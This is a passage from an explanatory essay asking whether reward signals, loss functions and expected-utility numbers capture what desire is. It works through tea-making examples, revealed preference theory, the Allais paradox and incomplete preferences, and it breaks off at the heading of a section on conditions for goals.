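# Whether loss functions and reward signals capture what wanting is

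## What desires, rewards and losses are

Desire, or wanting, is the state of mind of someone who wants something, such as a glass of water or news of an old friend. Philosophers have long argued about what this state consists in. Other disciplines have mostly avoided the argument and represented desires as numbers. Economists describe a person as maximising a utility function. Many neuroscientists describe the brain as learning from a reward signal, and AI researchers train programs by using a computer to increase a reward or reduce a loss. These numbers resemble desires closely enough that people talk about the two interchangeably. They speak of what a program "wants" when they mean what its designers rewarded, and of somebody's "reward function" when they mean what she cares about. Whether this is convenient shorthand or a mistake depends on what a desire is and what the numbers measure.

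### One person who wants tea

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) introduces the subject through Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, and if she can't have one right away, she will still feel the urge to get one. She finds the thought of tea pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant, her thoughts keep returning to it, and having tea seems like a good idea to her. These features usually occur together, but not always. Someone who craves a mango but has none in the house may be unwilling to go out for one, yet she still wants it. Philosophers have based a theory of desire on almost every one of these features, and some hold that a desire is whatever has enough of them.

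Even specifying what someone desires takes some care. Most theories treat a desire as a desire for a state of affairs, so if Nora wants tea, she wants something to be the case. She could own a cup of tea and never drink it, or drink one next year, and presumably neither would satisfy her. She wants to drink a cup soon, and she might still object if the tea were stale or contained arsenic. Anyone who assigns a number to "Nora gets tea" first has to decide which outcomes count, and Nora may never have decided that herself.

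Desires differ from beliefs in what philosophers call direction of fit. Nora believes that there is tea in the tin. If the tin is empty, her belief is wrong and she ought to give it up. She also wants to drink tea. If she has none, nothing is wrong with her desire, and the world has to change to satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares beliefs to statements and desires to commands, but notes that philosophers do not agree on what the comparison literally means. It may mean that beliefs ought to conform to the world and the world ought to conform to desires, or only that the world tends to cause beliefs and desires tend to cause changes in the world.

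Nora also wants to boil the kettle, but only because boiling it leads to tea, so that desire is instrumental. An intrinsic desire is a desire for something at least partly for its own sake. It can include other motives, as when a father wants his child to be well both for the child's sake and because he would otherwise lie awake. It is hard to tell from outside whether Nora's desire for tea is intrinsic, because she may really want the warmth or ten minutes away from her desk.

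Desires also persist when people aren't thinking about them. Nora wants to try new kinds of tea, which is why a new tin on her boyfriend's kitchen counter catches her eye. Until then her desire was standing, meaning that she had it but it was playing no part in her mind. When she sees the tin, the desire becomes occurrent, meaning that it now does something, such as turning her head or giving her a small delight. Some philosophers think only occurrent desires are real and treat standing ones as mere dispositions to produce them. Nora's case is difficult for this view because her standing desire seems to be what explains why she noticed the tin.

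### Her kitchen as a decision problem

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can improve its behaviour by interacting with its surroundings. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward signal. The reward function assigns a reward to each situation or action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. According to the technical overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent's goal is to choose the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards.

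In a small example with invented numbers, Nora is making tea in her kitchen. There are three states: the kettle is cold, the kettle is hot, or Nora has drunk her tea, which ends the problem. When the kettle is cold, she can boil it or sit. When it is hot, she can brew and drink the tea or sit. Sitting changes nothing and gives a reward of 0. Boiling the kettle is slightly bothersome and gives a reward of −1. Brewing and drinking the tea gives a reward of 10.

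Delay usually counts as well. Researchers multiply later rewards by a discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of waiting. The discounted return is then

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ = 0.9, ten points one step away count as nine now. The value of a state under a given policy is the return that the agent can expect from there, and a value function gives this figure, or an estimate of it, for every state. Take the policy of boiling the kettle and then brewing and drinking the tea. With the kettle hot, the value is simply the 10 to come. With the kettle cold it is

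V(cold) = −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.

Sitting forever is worth 0, and sitting for one step before boiling the kettle is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The best policy is to get up now, which is worth 8.

So boiling the kettle has a negative reward but begins a plan worth 8. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, says that grinding coffee beans is almost certainly not worthwhile in itself, but has expected value as a necessary step towards drinking the coffee. The difference between reward and value looks very like the difference between intrinsic and instrumental desires, with reward corresponding to what Nora wants for its own sake and value to what she wants along the way. I suspect a good deal of the formula's appeal comes from this similarity.

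Direction of fit weakens the likeness. A learner estimates the value of 8 from experience, and the estimate can be wrong. If the tin is empty, 8 was too high and the learner should lower it, just as one should revise a mistaken belief. Instrumental desires share some of this, since Nora will stop wanting to boil the kettle when she learns that there is no tea, but she will still want tea. If any number in the kitchen problem represents her desire for tea, it must be the reward of 10 rather than the value of 8.

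We still have to explain where the 10 comes from. A researcher writes a machine's reward function to tell the agent what to achieve, but nobody wrote one for Nora. Haas takes up what Juechems and Summerfield call the paradox of reward, which is that an animal receives only sensations from the world, such as the taste of an apple, and has to infer what they are worth. Evolution may have supplied mechanisms that turn some sensations into signals of pleasure. People may also set themselves goals, such as getting married, and compute reward from their distance to the goal. In that second case, reward depends on already having a goal, so it can hardly explain what having a goal is.

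### How utility and loss differ from reward

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent an agent's preferences among them. If Nora prefers tea to coffee and coffee to nothing, the numbers 10, 6 and 0 will do. She doesn't receive ten units of anything when she drinks tea, and the numbers would rank the outcomes just as well if she never learned from experience. Reward, by contrast, arrives in pieces while the agent acts, and the agent's learning rule uses it. If the return from a whole course of events is treated as its utility, then maximising expected reward is an instance of maximising expected utility, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* notes.

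A loss function measures error, and it is further from desire than a reward signal is. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) explains loss functions for neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The loss is high when the network's output is far from a target in the training data, and zero when the two match. The training procedure uses calculus to find which tiny change to each parameter would lower the loss most steeply, makes the change, and repeats. Serrano and colleagues compare this to a hiker in the mountains at night who feels for the steepest way down and takes one careful step at a time.

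Suppose an engineer trains a network to predict whether Nora will make tea in the next hour. The network outputs 0.7, and she does make tea, so the target is 1. With squared error as the loss function, the loss is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters, the output for the same case rises to 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.04. The network never receives the loss as an input. The training procedure computes it and uses it to change the network, which runs without it once training is over. Serrano and colleagues liken a loss function to a stern teacher who deducts points for mistakes, which is apt if the student never sees the marks. A network with almost no loss on this task is very good at predicting the behavior of someone who wants tea, but it would be strange to conclude that the network wants tea or wants Nora to have some.

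Several of these quantities can apply to one machine at once. In reinforcement learning with neural networks, the machine receives rewards as it interacts with its environment, and the training procedure typically uses those rewards to compute a loss, which it then uses to adjust the parameters. An observer could also infer a utility function from the machine's choices. The question of whether the machine wants "the objective" is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies whether that means the reward, the loss or the utility function.

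### The argument that a formula is only a model

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that several common methods for making AI systems do what people want are based on the assumption that a reward or utility function models human preferences well. One of these methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from people's judgments of the system's outputs.

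One objection is that a formula for Nora's desire is only a model of the desire, because any formula selects some of its features and drops the rest. The kitchen problem includes her actions and a number for tea, but it leaves out any urge, pleasure or thoughts wandering back to the kettle, and nothing in it changes when a standing desire becomes occurrent. Other formulas would serve equally well, and the modeller chose the three states and the figure of 10 without consulting Nora.

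A forum post, *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, makes part of this argument. It grants that an "insanely complex" utility function could in principle model a person's preferences, but replies that there are infinitely many other ways to model them, so the question is which model is most useful and least misleading. *The math is not the territory* (Andrews 2021) supplies the relevant philosophy of science, though its target is the free energy principle, a mathematical framework for brains and other self-organising systems. Andrews divides a model into a structure, the bare mathematics, and a construal, what the modeller takes the mathematics to represent. For example, in 1910 Alfred Lotka proposed a set of equations for chemical reactions that catalyse themselves. In 1926 Vito Volterra used formally equivalent equations to explain why predatory fish in the Adriatic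 had flourished while the First World War kept most fishing boats away. The mathematics is about fish only when someone construes it that way. Andrews uses the word "reification" for the error of mistaking part of a model for part of the world.

It is easy to find a rival formula that fits Nora's behaviour in the kitchen. Suppose that boiling the kettle is no bother, with a reward of 0, but that Nora is more impatient, with γ = 0.8. Then V(cold) = 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8, as before. V(hot) is still 10, and the best policy is still to boil the kettle at once. We therefore cannot tell from her behaviour in this kitchen whether she dislikes fuss, as in the first set of numbers, or waiting, as in the second.

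Further observations can distinguish some rival reward formulas. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a theory by Keramati and Gutkin in which drive reflects how far the body's internal state is from its optimum, and reward is the fall in drive that an outcome brings. Suppose Nora is four units short of fluid and a cup of tea supplies three. On the simplest measure of distance, the first cup lowers her drive from 4 to 1, a reward of 3. A second cup takes her two units past the optimum, so her drive rises from 1 to 2 and the reward is −1. Both this formula and the fixed reward of 10 make the first cup worth drinking, but only the fixed reward makes the second cup, and every later one, worth drinking too. "Other formulas serve equally well" is therefore a claim about a particular set of observations, and further observations may refute it.

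An equation is not a state of mind, but its terms can still refer to something real. Volterra's equations described fish populations in the Adriatic, and their term for predators stood for something a biologist had measured. A model can contain such a term even if it leaves things out, has rivals and owes its existence to a modeller. Kirchhoff, introducing *The Idealized Mind* (2025), argues that models of the mind rely on idealised terms which, like the ideal gas of physics, have no counterpart in reality, and that the brain does not literally compute anything. On this view such models can still be useful, but it is a mistake to attribute the idealisation to the brain itself. Whether "reward" refers to something real or is only an idealisation is a question about brains, which cannot be answered just by pointing out that a formula is a model.

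The claim that the formula belongs to the modeller needs amending for machines. Volterra's equations described fish populations without affecting them. A researcher writes the reward function, but the computer then calculates the reward, and the learning rule uses it to change the agent.

Three questions therefore need separate answers. Does a formula summarise or predict what people do when they want things? Does some part of it correspond to a real state of the person? Would implementing it be enough to make a system want something?

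A formula can describe a person's choices without identifying any state inside the person. Haas reports that neoclassical economists mainly treat value as a theoretical construct, saying that people choose as if they maximised an internal value function. Neuroeconomists, who study how the brain makes choices, hold that it actually assigns values to the options. They infer from a participant's choices how much that person values each option, then compare these estimates with the person's neural signals. A match would be evidence of a real state, but not that the state is a desire. What the reward function corresponds to in a person is even less settled. The organisers of UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium* count the interpretation of "reward" among the field's underexamined commitments. In a talk there, Paul de Font-Reaulx defended the view that biological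 reward signals are evidence about a more basic quantity of value, which the mind represents and optimises for. If so, even the reward signal is closer to perception than to desire, and we have to look elsewhere for wanting.

Even if the number names a real state, implementing that state may not be enough for wanting. Suppose a signal in Nora's brain does carry the 10. A robot running the three-state program in her kitchen also has a 10, and boils the kettle as promptly as she does. Whether it wants tea depends on what else wanting requires. A functional account defines desire by its causes, its effects or its job. A phenomenal account makes conscious feeling essential to desire. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes a widely endorsed picture, owing much to David Hume, on which desire works with belief to produce action and is distinguished by this function, "not by the presence of any particular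 feeling". On that picture, if the robot doesn't want tea, it is because its program does too little. It has a number for tea but hardly anything that could be called a belief. If feeling is essential, a program that did more still may not give the robot a desire.

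## What utility numbers derived from choices stand for

Utilities of 10 for tea, 6 for coffee and 0 for nothing rank Nora's options, but so would any other three numbers in descending order. If Nora also makes choices that involve risk, economists can derive numbers that reflect how far apart her options are as well as their order. The method rests on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Anyone who hopes to find wanting in patterns of choice, and to measure it, will probably start from this theorem.

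Utility numbers derived from choices represent preferences, which, unlike desires, are comparative. Someone who has to break either an arm or a leg may prefer to break the arm without wanting to.

### From indifference to a number

In this theory, a lottery is any option that leads to different outcomes with known probabilities, such as an even chance of tea or water. The theorem assumes that Nora's preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues state informally in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she also prefers tea to water. If she preferred water to tea instead, a trader could charge her a penny for each swap to a drink she preferred, and after three swaps she would have her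 original drink and three pennies less.

Continuity means that her preferences vary gradually with the probabilities. If she ranks coffee between tea and water, some lottery over tea and water is just as good to her as coffee. Independence means that mixing each of two options with the same chance of a third does not change which one she prefers. If she prefers tea to coffee, she also prefers a coin toss for tea or water to a coin toss for coffee or water.

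If Nora's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a way to assign numbers to the outcomes so that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Expected utility is the average of the utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

To find the numbers for tea, coffee and water, an economist first picks values for the best and the worst, say u(tea) = 1 and u(water) = 0. Nora then chooses between a certain cup of coffee and a lottery that gives her tea with probability p and water otherwise. At p = 0.9 she takes the lottery, and at p = 0.3 she takes the coffee. The economist adjusts p until she doesn't mind which she gets. Suppose this happens at p = 0.6. Then

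u(coffee) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

So far the 0.6 only records Nora's past choices. The theory becomes testable when the economist uses it to predict another choice. Lottery L gives Nora an even chance of coffee or water. Lottery M gives her tea with probability 0.2, coffee with probability 0.2 and water with probability 0.6. Since coffee is as good to her as a 0.6 chance of tea, the economist can use independence to replace the coffee in both lotteries with that chance. L then amounts to a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 chance of tea, and M to a 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.32 chance, so Nora should prefer M. The general proof uses the same substitution to reduce every lottery to a chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise. The preferred lottery is then the one with the larger chance of the best outcome.

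The procedure can fail at the first step. If the worst outcome is a cup of tea with arsenic in it, Nora may say that any gamble with a risk of poisoning, however small, is worse than a safe cup of coffee. She would then violate continuity, and poisoned tea would have no number on the same scale as the other outcomes. But she probably accepts a small risk of death when she crosses a busy road to get to the café.

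### Changing the scale

The economist chose the values 1 and 0 freely. Any other pair would have done, provided that tea got the higher number, and the number for coffee would have moved to match. In general, one can multiply all the utilities by a positive number a and add any number b:

u′ = au + b.

Expected utility is an average, so a positive linear change to the utilities changes it in the same way and keeps the lotteries in order. No other kind of change does this for all lotteries. Squaring Nora's numbers, for example, gives 1, 0.36 and 0, which keeps the drinks in order but puts coffee, at 0.36, below the lottery, at 0.6, although she is indifferent between them. The scale is therefore unique only up to a positive linear change.

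| Scale | Tea | Coffee | Water | Tea ÷ coffee | (Tea − coffee) ÷ (coffee − water) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Times 10 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Times 10, minus 2 | 8 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Times 10, plus 20 | 30 | 26 | 20 | 1.15 | 0.67 |

All four rows predict the same choices. In the third row tea has twice the utility of coffee, but only as a result of subtracting 2, so the theorem doesn't support the claim that Nora wants tea twice as much. Water's minus sign doesn't mean that she dislikes water, either. Her choices would yield the same numbers whether she was happy with all three drinks or dreaded them all. The last column is the same in every row because Nora's step from coffee up to tea is two thirds of her step from water up to coffee, whichever scale the economist picks.

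Nora's choices don't establish that the two thirds measures how strongly she wants things. Suppose her brother feels exactly as she does about the three drinks but hates taking chances. He may hold on to his coffee until the lottery offers a 0.8 chance of tea, and his utility for coffee is then 0.8. The two differ in their attitude to risk, and the number doesn't separate that from the strength of a desire. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) make the related point that the freedom to rescale utility would become troublesome if one wanted to treat it as a measure of satisfaction, with levels or units that could be compared between people. They add that many economists reject that use.

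### The comparison with temperature

Utility can be rescaled in the same way as temperature. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, so 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius become 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The second number is twice the first in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit. On both scales, the step from the first temperature to the second is half the step from the second to the third. People chose the zero and the unit of each scale, but water in a kettle gets hotter whichever scale they use. So the fact that utility can be rescaled is not evidence that it is unreal.

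The similarity between utility and temperature scales is not evidence that utility is real. Physicists had other grounds for believing in temperature. Thermometers that work by quite different mechanisms agree with one another, and temperature helps to explain why the mercury rises. Physicists eventually found a zero that isn't set by convention, which made ratios of temperatures meaningful. On the Kelvin scale, which starts from that zero, 20 degrees Celsius is about 3.5 per cent hotter than 10.

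A footballer's scoring average, by contrast, summarises the goals she has scored and helps to predict how many she will score next season, but it doesn't cause her to score. If Nora's 0.6 resembles a temperature, it measures a state that makes her choose as she does, and other instruments should be able to detect that state too. Dietrich and List cite the economist John Harsanyi's remark that we have two indicators of the utility other people attach to things: their choices and their expressions of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. If the number instead resembles a scoring average, a second instrument would have nothing to detect.

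### Utility as a summary of choice

Many economists have held that utility numbers summarize choices, as a scoring average summarizes a player's games. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) begins its history in 1938, when Paul Samuelson set out to rid economics of utility, which economists widely considered unmeasurable. He wanted to derive the laws of consumer demand from observable restrictions on choice alone. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker found further restrictions that were sufficient to do so, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite record of choices. Samuelson's attempt to remove utility thus led to methods for calculating it. Economists now use such methods to estimate a utility function from the choices they have observed and to predict the ones they haven't.

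This approach is called revealed preference theory. On its behavioural reading, "Nora prefers tea to coffee" just means that she chooses tea, or would choose it, when she could have either. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended this reading combatively in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). Dietrich and List summarise Gul and Pesendorfer as holding that only evidence about choices should count for or against an economic theory, that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory, and that economists should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of something.

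Dietrich and List reply that the evidence a science can use tends to grow, as it did when microscopes improved. They also reply that a theory may be about more than its evidence. Archaeologists, for example, use the pots they dig up to develop theories about how people lived. Whether people maximise anything is an empirical question.

Thoma (2021) gives a more careful defence of the behavioural reading in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, one that doesn't depend on a general suspicion of minds. People choose in different ways. Nora sometimes makes tea out of habit, sometimes after weighing it against coffee, and sometimes because her guest is having tea and she feels she should join in. If her choices are consistent, one utility function can represent them all, and the economist doesn't need to specify what caused them. Researchers have also fruitfully applied the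 theory to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs from Nora's. If the numbers had to stand for a particular mental state, the theory would apply only to creatures that have that state.

Thoma also doubts that the theory's preferences can be desires. In one of her examples, a woman drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Her choices are inconsistent if the options are just coffee and tea, so the theorist describes them more finely, for example as coffee on an ordinary day and tea before a meeting. Ordinary desires are much coarser. The woman likes the taste of coffee and wants to be calm, but she may never have formed an attitude to coffee on a day without meetings. Thoma concludes that we have to infer people's desires from the whole pattern of their fine-grained preferences, and that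 we can do this without treating those preferences as mental states.

Nora's 0.6 is hard to read as the strength of her desire for coffee, because it is the utility of a complete outcome and reflects everything she cares about in that outcome. If coffee keeps her awake, 0.6 may reflect a very strong desire for coffee combined with a strong desire to sleep. A friend who cares little for coffee and sleeps soundly after drinking it could have the same 0.6.

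### Preferences as causes of choice

The alternative is mentalism, the view that preferences are mental states that, together with beliefs, cause people's choices. Beck defends the two standard arguments for it.

One objection is that revealed preferences make explanations of choice circular. People say that Nora took the tea because she preferred it, but if her preference is only a pattern in her choices, this amounts to saying that she chose tea because she chooses tea. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that the objection relies on a view of explanation that revealed preference theorists should reject. On the unificationist view, one explains something by bringing it under a pattern that covers many other things. This lets the behaviourist avoid circularity, since it can be informative to learn that Nora's choice this morning fits the same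 pattern as many other choices. But it also concedes that a preference, understood this way, didn't cause her to take the tea.

The other argument is about belief. Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. An economist who looks only at behaviour will conclude that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful, and will predict Sam's next meal badly. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts what she calls a limited mentalism, on which economists must describe the options as the agent believes them to be but can still define preference by choice. According to Beck, she proposes that the description include any feature whose believed presence or absence would change the choice. Beck objects that these are just the features the agent's motives respond to, so the description still includes information about motives. Beck seems right about what the features are,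 but Thoma can reply that an economist may discover which features make a difference by watching choices, without knowing why they do.

Mentalists differ on what a preference is. Thoma reports that Daniel Hausman takes it to be a total comparative evaluation, so Nora prefers tea to coffee if she judges tea better, taking into account everything she considers relevant. In "Rational Fools" (1977), Amartya Sen warns against using any such ranking to represent too much. He distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If the thought of other people being tortured makes you sick, you act from sympathy when you try to stop it, and you benefit if you succeed. If it doesn't make you feel worse off but you think it wrong and are ready to act, that is commitment. Economists who use one ranking to represent both a person's choices and her welfare can't account for someone who knowingly chooses what is worse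 for herself. Her choices may be perfectly consistent and still be poor evidence of what she would enjoy.

Dietrich and List discuss a later example of Sen's. A dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and politely takes the medium. When the large one is gone, the same guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples produces both choices, since the guest chooses the medium over the small in the first case and the small over the medium in the second. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, seeking the host's approval, or acting on a preference about complete situations, such as having the second-largest apple on offer. All three explanations can fit these choices. According to Dietrich and List, there is still a fact about which is correct, because the explanations involve different processes and experiences in the guest.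 One could investigate which is correct by asking the guest or by offering the guest fruit in other circumstances.

Commenters on the forum post *Against utility functions* argue over a similar case, in which a man wants a relationship whenever he is single and wants to be single whenever he is in a relationship. One commenter suggests that he wants both intimacy and freedom all along and only notices whichever he lacks. Another asks how to distinguish him from a man who likes to alternate, as people alternate between sleeping and waking. Someone replies, "By talking to him." That seems an ordinary way to find out what somebody wants, but a strict behaviourist about evidence cannot use it.

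Dietrich and List's main argument for mentalism draws on ordinary scientific practice. Physicists believe in electrons because their best theories could not be true without them. Our best theories of individual choice include functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs. Since preferences motivate action, we should provisionally accept that people have the corresponding mental states, unless we have independent reasons to doubt the theories. Dietrich and List allow that a theory may idealise these states, just as a physical theory simplifies a volcano.

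Beck adds that mentalists can have a black box too. On a functional account, any mechanism that plays the role of a preference counts as one, whatever its parts are and whether or not Nora is aware of them. Similarly, countless arrangements of molecules have the same temperature. Beck then imagines that economists observe Thoma's coffee drinker only on days without meetings. A function that always ranks coffee above tea fits every choice they have seen, but it is false as a claim about the mechanism behind her choices, because a meeting would change what she drinks. This counts against a behaviourist who considers only actual choices, but it has less force against Thoma, whose definition includes hypothetical choices.

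Once hypothetical choices count, however, the mentalist and behaviourist readings become similar. Nora may prefer a dry Saturday to a wet one, though she can't choose the weather. If it is true that she would choose the dry one, something about her now presumably makes it true. A mentalist calls this a preference, while a behaviourist doesn't name it. Leaving it unnamed may be sensible for an economist forecasting the demand for umbrellas, but it is less sensible for anyone asking what wanting is.

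### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais proposed in 1953 what became the best-known independent reason to doubt the theory. People choose between A and B, and then between C and D:

- A: 100 million francs for certain.
- B: a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.
- C: an 11 per cent chance of 100 million and an 89 per cent chance of nothing.
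- D: a 10 per cent chance of 500 million and a 90 per cent chance of nothing.

Many people choose A and D. They would rather have a certain fortune than run even a small risk of ending up with nothing, but when they will probably get nothing anyway, they go for the larger prize. No utilities fit both choices. Write u₅, u₁ and u₀ for the utilities of 500 million, 100 million and nothing. Preferring A to B means that

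u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.89u₁ + 0.01u₀, and therefore 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀.

Preferring D to C means that

0.10u₅ + 0.90u₀ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀, and therefore 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁.

The two conclusions contradict each other. It is easiest to see which axiom is at fault if someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets and the options pay as follows, in millions:

| Ticket | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
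| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2–11 | 100 | 500 | 100 | 500 |
| 12–100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

On tickets 12 to 100, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C, and B is identical to D. Under the independence axiom, tickets 12 to 100 should make no difference to either choice, so anyone who chooses A over B should also choose C over D.

One response is that people approximate the theory and make mistakes. AI researchers who infer preferences from behaviour often build this into their models. The most common such model, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes, is Boltzmann rationality, on which the probability of choosing option c is proportional to

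exp(β × EU(c)),

where β is high for someone who nearly always picks the best option and zero for someone who picks at random. Between two options, only the difference in expected utility matters. If tea is worth 10, coffee 6 and β is 0.5, Nora chooses tea about 88 per cent of the time. Adding a constant to both utilities changes nothing, and neither does doubling them while halving β.

Noise of this kind can't explain the Allais choices. The difference in expected utility between A and B is 0.11u₁ − 0.10u₅ − 0.01u₀, the same as between C and D. The model therefore predicts that the same share of people will choose A over B as choose C over D. If most people choose A and most choose D, the model is wrong however large the errors are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say more generally that people depart from the theory in systematic ways. They think prospect theory, which allows for distorted judgments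 of high and low probabilities, describes many of these departures better.

Others say that expected utility theory is an ideal rather than a description, and that people who choose A and D are making a mistake they would correct if they noticed it. Leonard Savage, who extended the utility theorem to cases where the probabilities are a matter of personal judgment, did correct it. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he admits that he first chose A and D, then works through the table of tickets and switches from D to C, regarding his earlier choice as an error. But a commenter on *Against utility functions* points out that many apparently intelligent and rational people keep their choices after someone has shown them the violation, and tentatively concludes that the axioms are at fault. If many people do this after reflection, it weakens the case for an ideal of rationality that relies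 on their reflective endorsement.

Even if the axioms can be defended as an ideal, a utility function that satisfies them may not measure a person's current preferences as a thermometer measures a kitchen's current temperature. If Nora chooses A and D, which together violate the axioms, the function would describe how she would choose after revising her preferences, and it can't show which of the two choices she would revise. Savage gave up D, but giving up A would also have restored consistency.

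Someone who wants to keep both the axioms and the choices can describe the outcomes more finely, as with the coffee and the meeting. Getting nothing after turning down a certain 100 million is worse than just getting nothing, because of the regret. If nothing is worth 0, 100 million is worth 1 and 500 million is worth 1.2, then C is worth 0.11 and D is worth 0.12. Without regret, B is worth 0.12 + 0.89 = 1.01, more than A, which is worth 1. If getting nothing with regret is worth −2, B falls to 0.99, below A, and the choices fit the axioms. This may well be the right account of some people, and one could test it by asking them or by arranging that they never learn what they missed. But if the theorist adds regret only because the choices require it, the fit is worthless, since any behaviour maximises some function when outcomes can be redescribed freely enough.

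### Where there may be no number to find

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* directs much of its criticism at completeness. Suppose someone must choose between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to one with material security but no political freedoms. She may be unable to say that either is better. This doesn't mean she is indifferent. If she were, a small bonus, such as a free removal van, should make her prefer emigrating, and it probably won't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, and they cite experimental work which found that people have incomplete preferences.

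A utility function can't represent a gap in someone's preferences. If staying and emigrating get unequal numbers, the function implies a preference between them that she lacks. If they get equal numbers, emigrating with the van gets a higher number than staying, which implies another preference she lacks.

Defenders of completeness argue that gaps in a person's preferences leave her open to exploitation. For example, a woman may have no preference between staying (S) and emigrating (E), or between emigrating and staying with slightly less money (S−). If a trader offers her E in exchange for S, and then S− in exchange for E, she may accept both swaps and end up with S−, which is worse than the S she began with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit Elliott Thornley with the reply that she can protect herself by refusing any option worse than one she has already turned down. Since she gave up S, she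 would refuse S−. This rule lets her keep her gaps without losing anything, and on their view rationality doesn't require her to fill them in.

Another doubt about utility functions concerns how decisions unfold over time. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* favours decision field theory, in which a person's attention moves between the possible consequences of each option. Each moment of attention adds some weight for or against an option, and the person acts when one option's total reaches a threshold. In the post's example, option A gains 200 units in one event and loses 200 in another, while option B loses 500 in the first event and gains 500 in the second. If the first event has a probability of 0.6, A has an expected utility of 40 and B of −100, so an expected-utility maximiser always chooses A. A person whose attention dwells on the second event may choose B. Under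 time pressure the threshold is low, and people tend to stick with the status quo.

Commenters replied that simple utility models predict well in the cases that matter. For example, people buy less of something when its price rises, and predicting this doesn't require a theory of wandering attention. The author partly conceded, saying that such models are useful simplifications in some situations. That fairly settles the practical dispute but leaves open what the numbers refer to. Decision field theory still assumes values in the head, since it assigns payoffs to outcomes, but it implies that a number calculated from someone's choices mixes those values with her attention, her decision threshold and how much time she had.

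The dispute over *Against utility functions* also concerns the gap between choices and the mechanism that produces them. *Against utility functions* calls utility functions at best an occasionally useful metaphor. A commenter objects that utility is the structure any consistent preference ordering must have if it respects probability. The author answers that the theorem behind this claim has hidden assumptions, such as that people know the probabilities exactly and can compute utilities in time to act. Another commenter replies that the theorem makes no such assumptions, and that these would be requirements for an agent that chose by consulting a stored utility function. This last reply is correct. Nora can satisfy the axioms without doing any arithmetic, so her limited ability to calculate doesn't refute the theorem, and the theorem can't show that she has a utility function in her head.

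Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a preference shows that someone ranks one thing above another, but not why. This objection would hold even if everyone's preferences were complete and consistent. They propose to model decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options under separate concepts, such as whether an action is honest and whether it is helpful. She then weighs these evaluations against one another as far as she can, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, she decides. In this model, utility is at most a product of the second stage. Two people may rank every option the same way, one out of honesty and the other out of fear of being caught, but their rankings will differ once lying becomes safe.

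Later work on AI alignment has mostly taken this criticism further. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the practice of training AI systems on people's preferences back to revealed preference theory, and objects that developers have substituted preferences for values. *Position* (2026), subtitled *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, also rejects matching preferences as a goal, but argues that the deeper problem is the preferences themselves, which often drive societal dysfunction even when they are coherent and locally legitimate. Someone could accept this argument and still think that utility numbers measure preferences accurately.

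## What a reward function cannot express and what behaviour cannot reveal

Describing a goal with rewards rather than a utility function means dividing the worth of a whole course of events among its steps. In 2004 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed that this is always possible. His reward hypothesis is that we can think of every goal and purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it among the dogmas that have shaped the field.

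The hypothesis concerns goals, and not every desire is a goal. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, take goals to control behaviour, while a desire may have no effect on what someone does. Someone who craves a mango but won't go out for one has a desire but no goal in this sense. Even for goals, the hypothesis holds only under certain conditions.

### Five conditions on a goal

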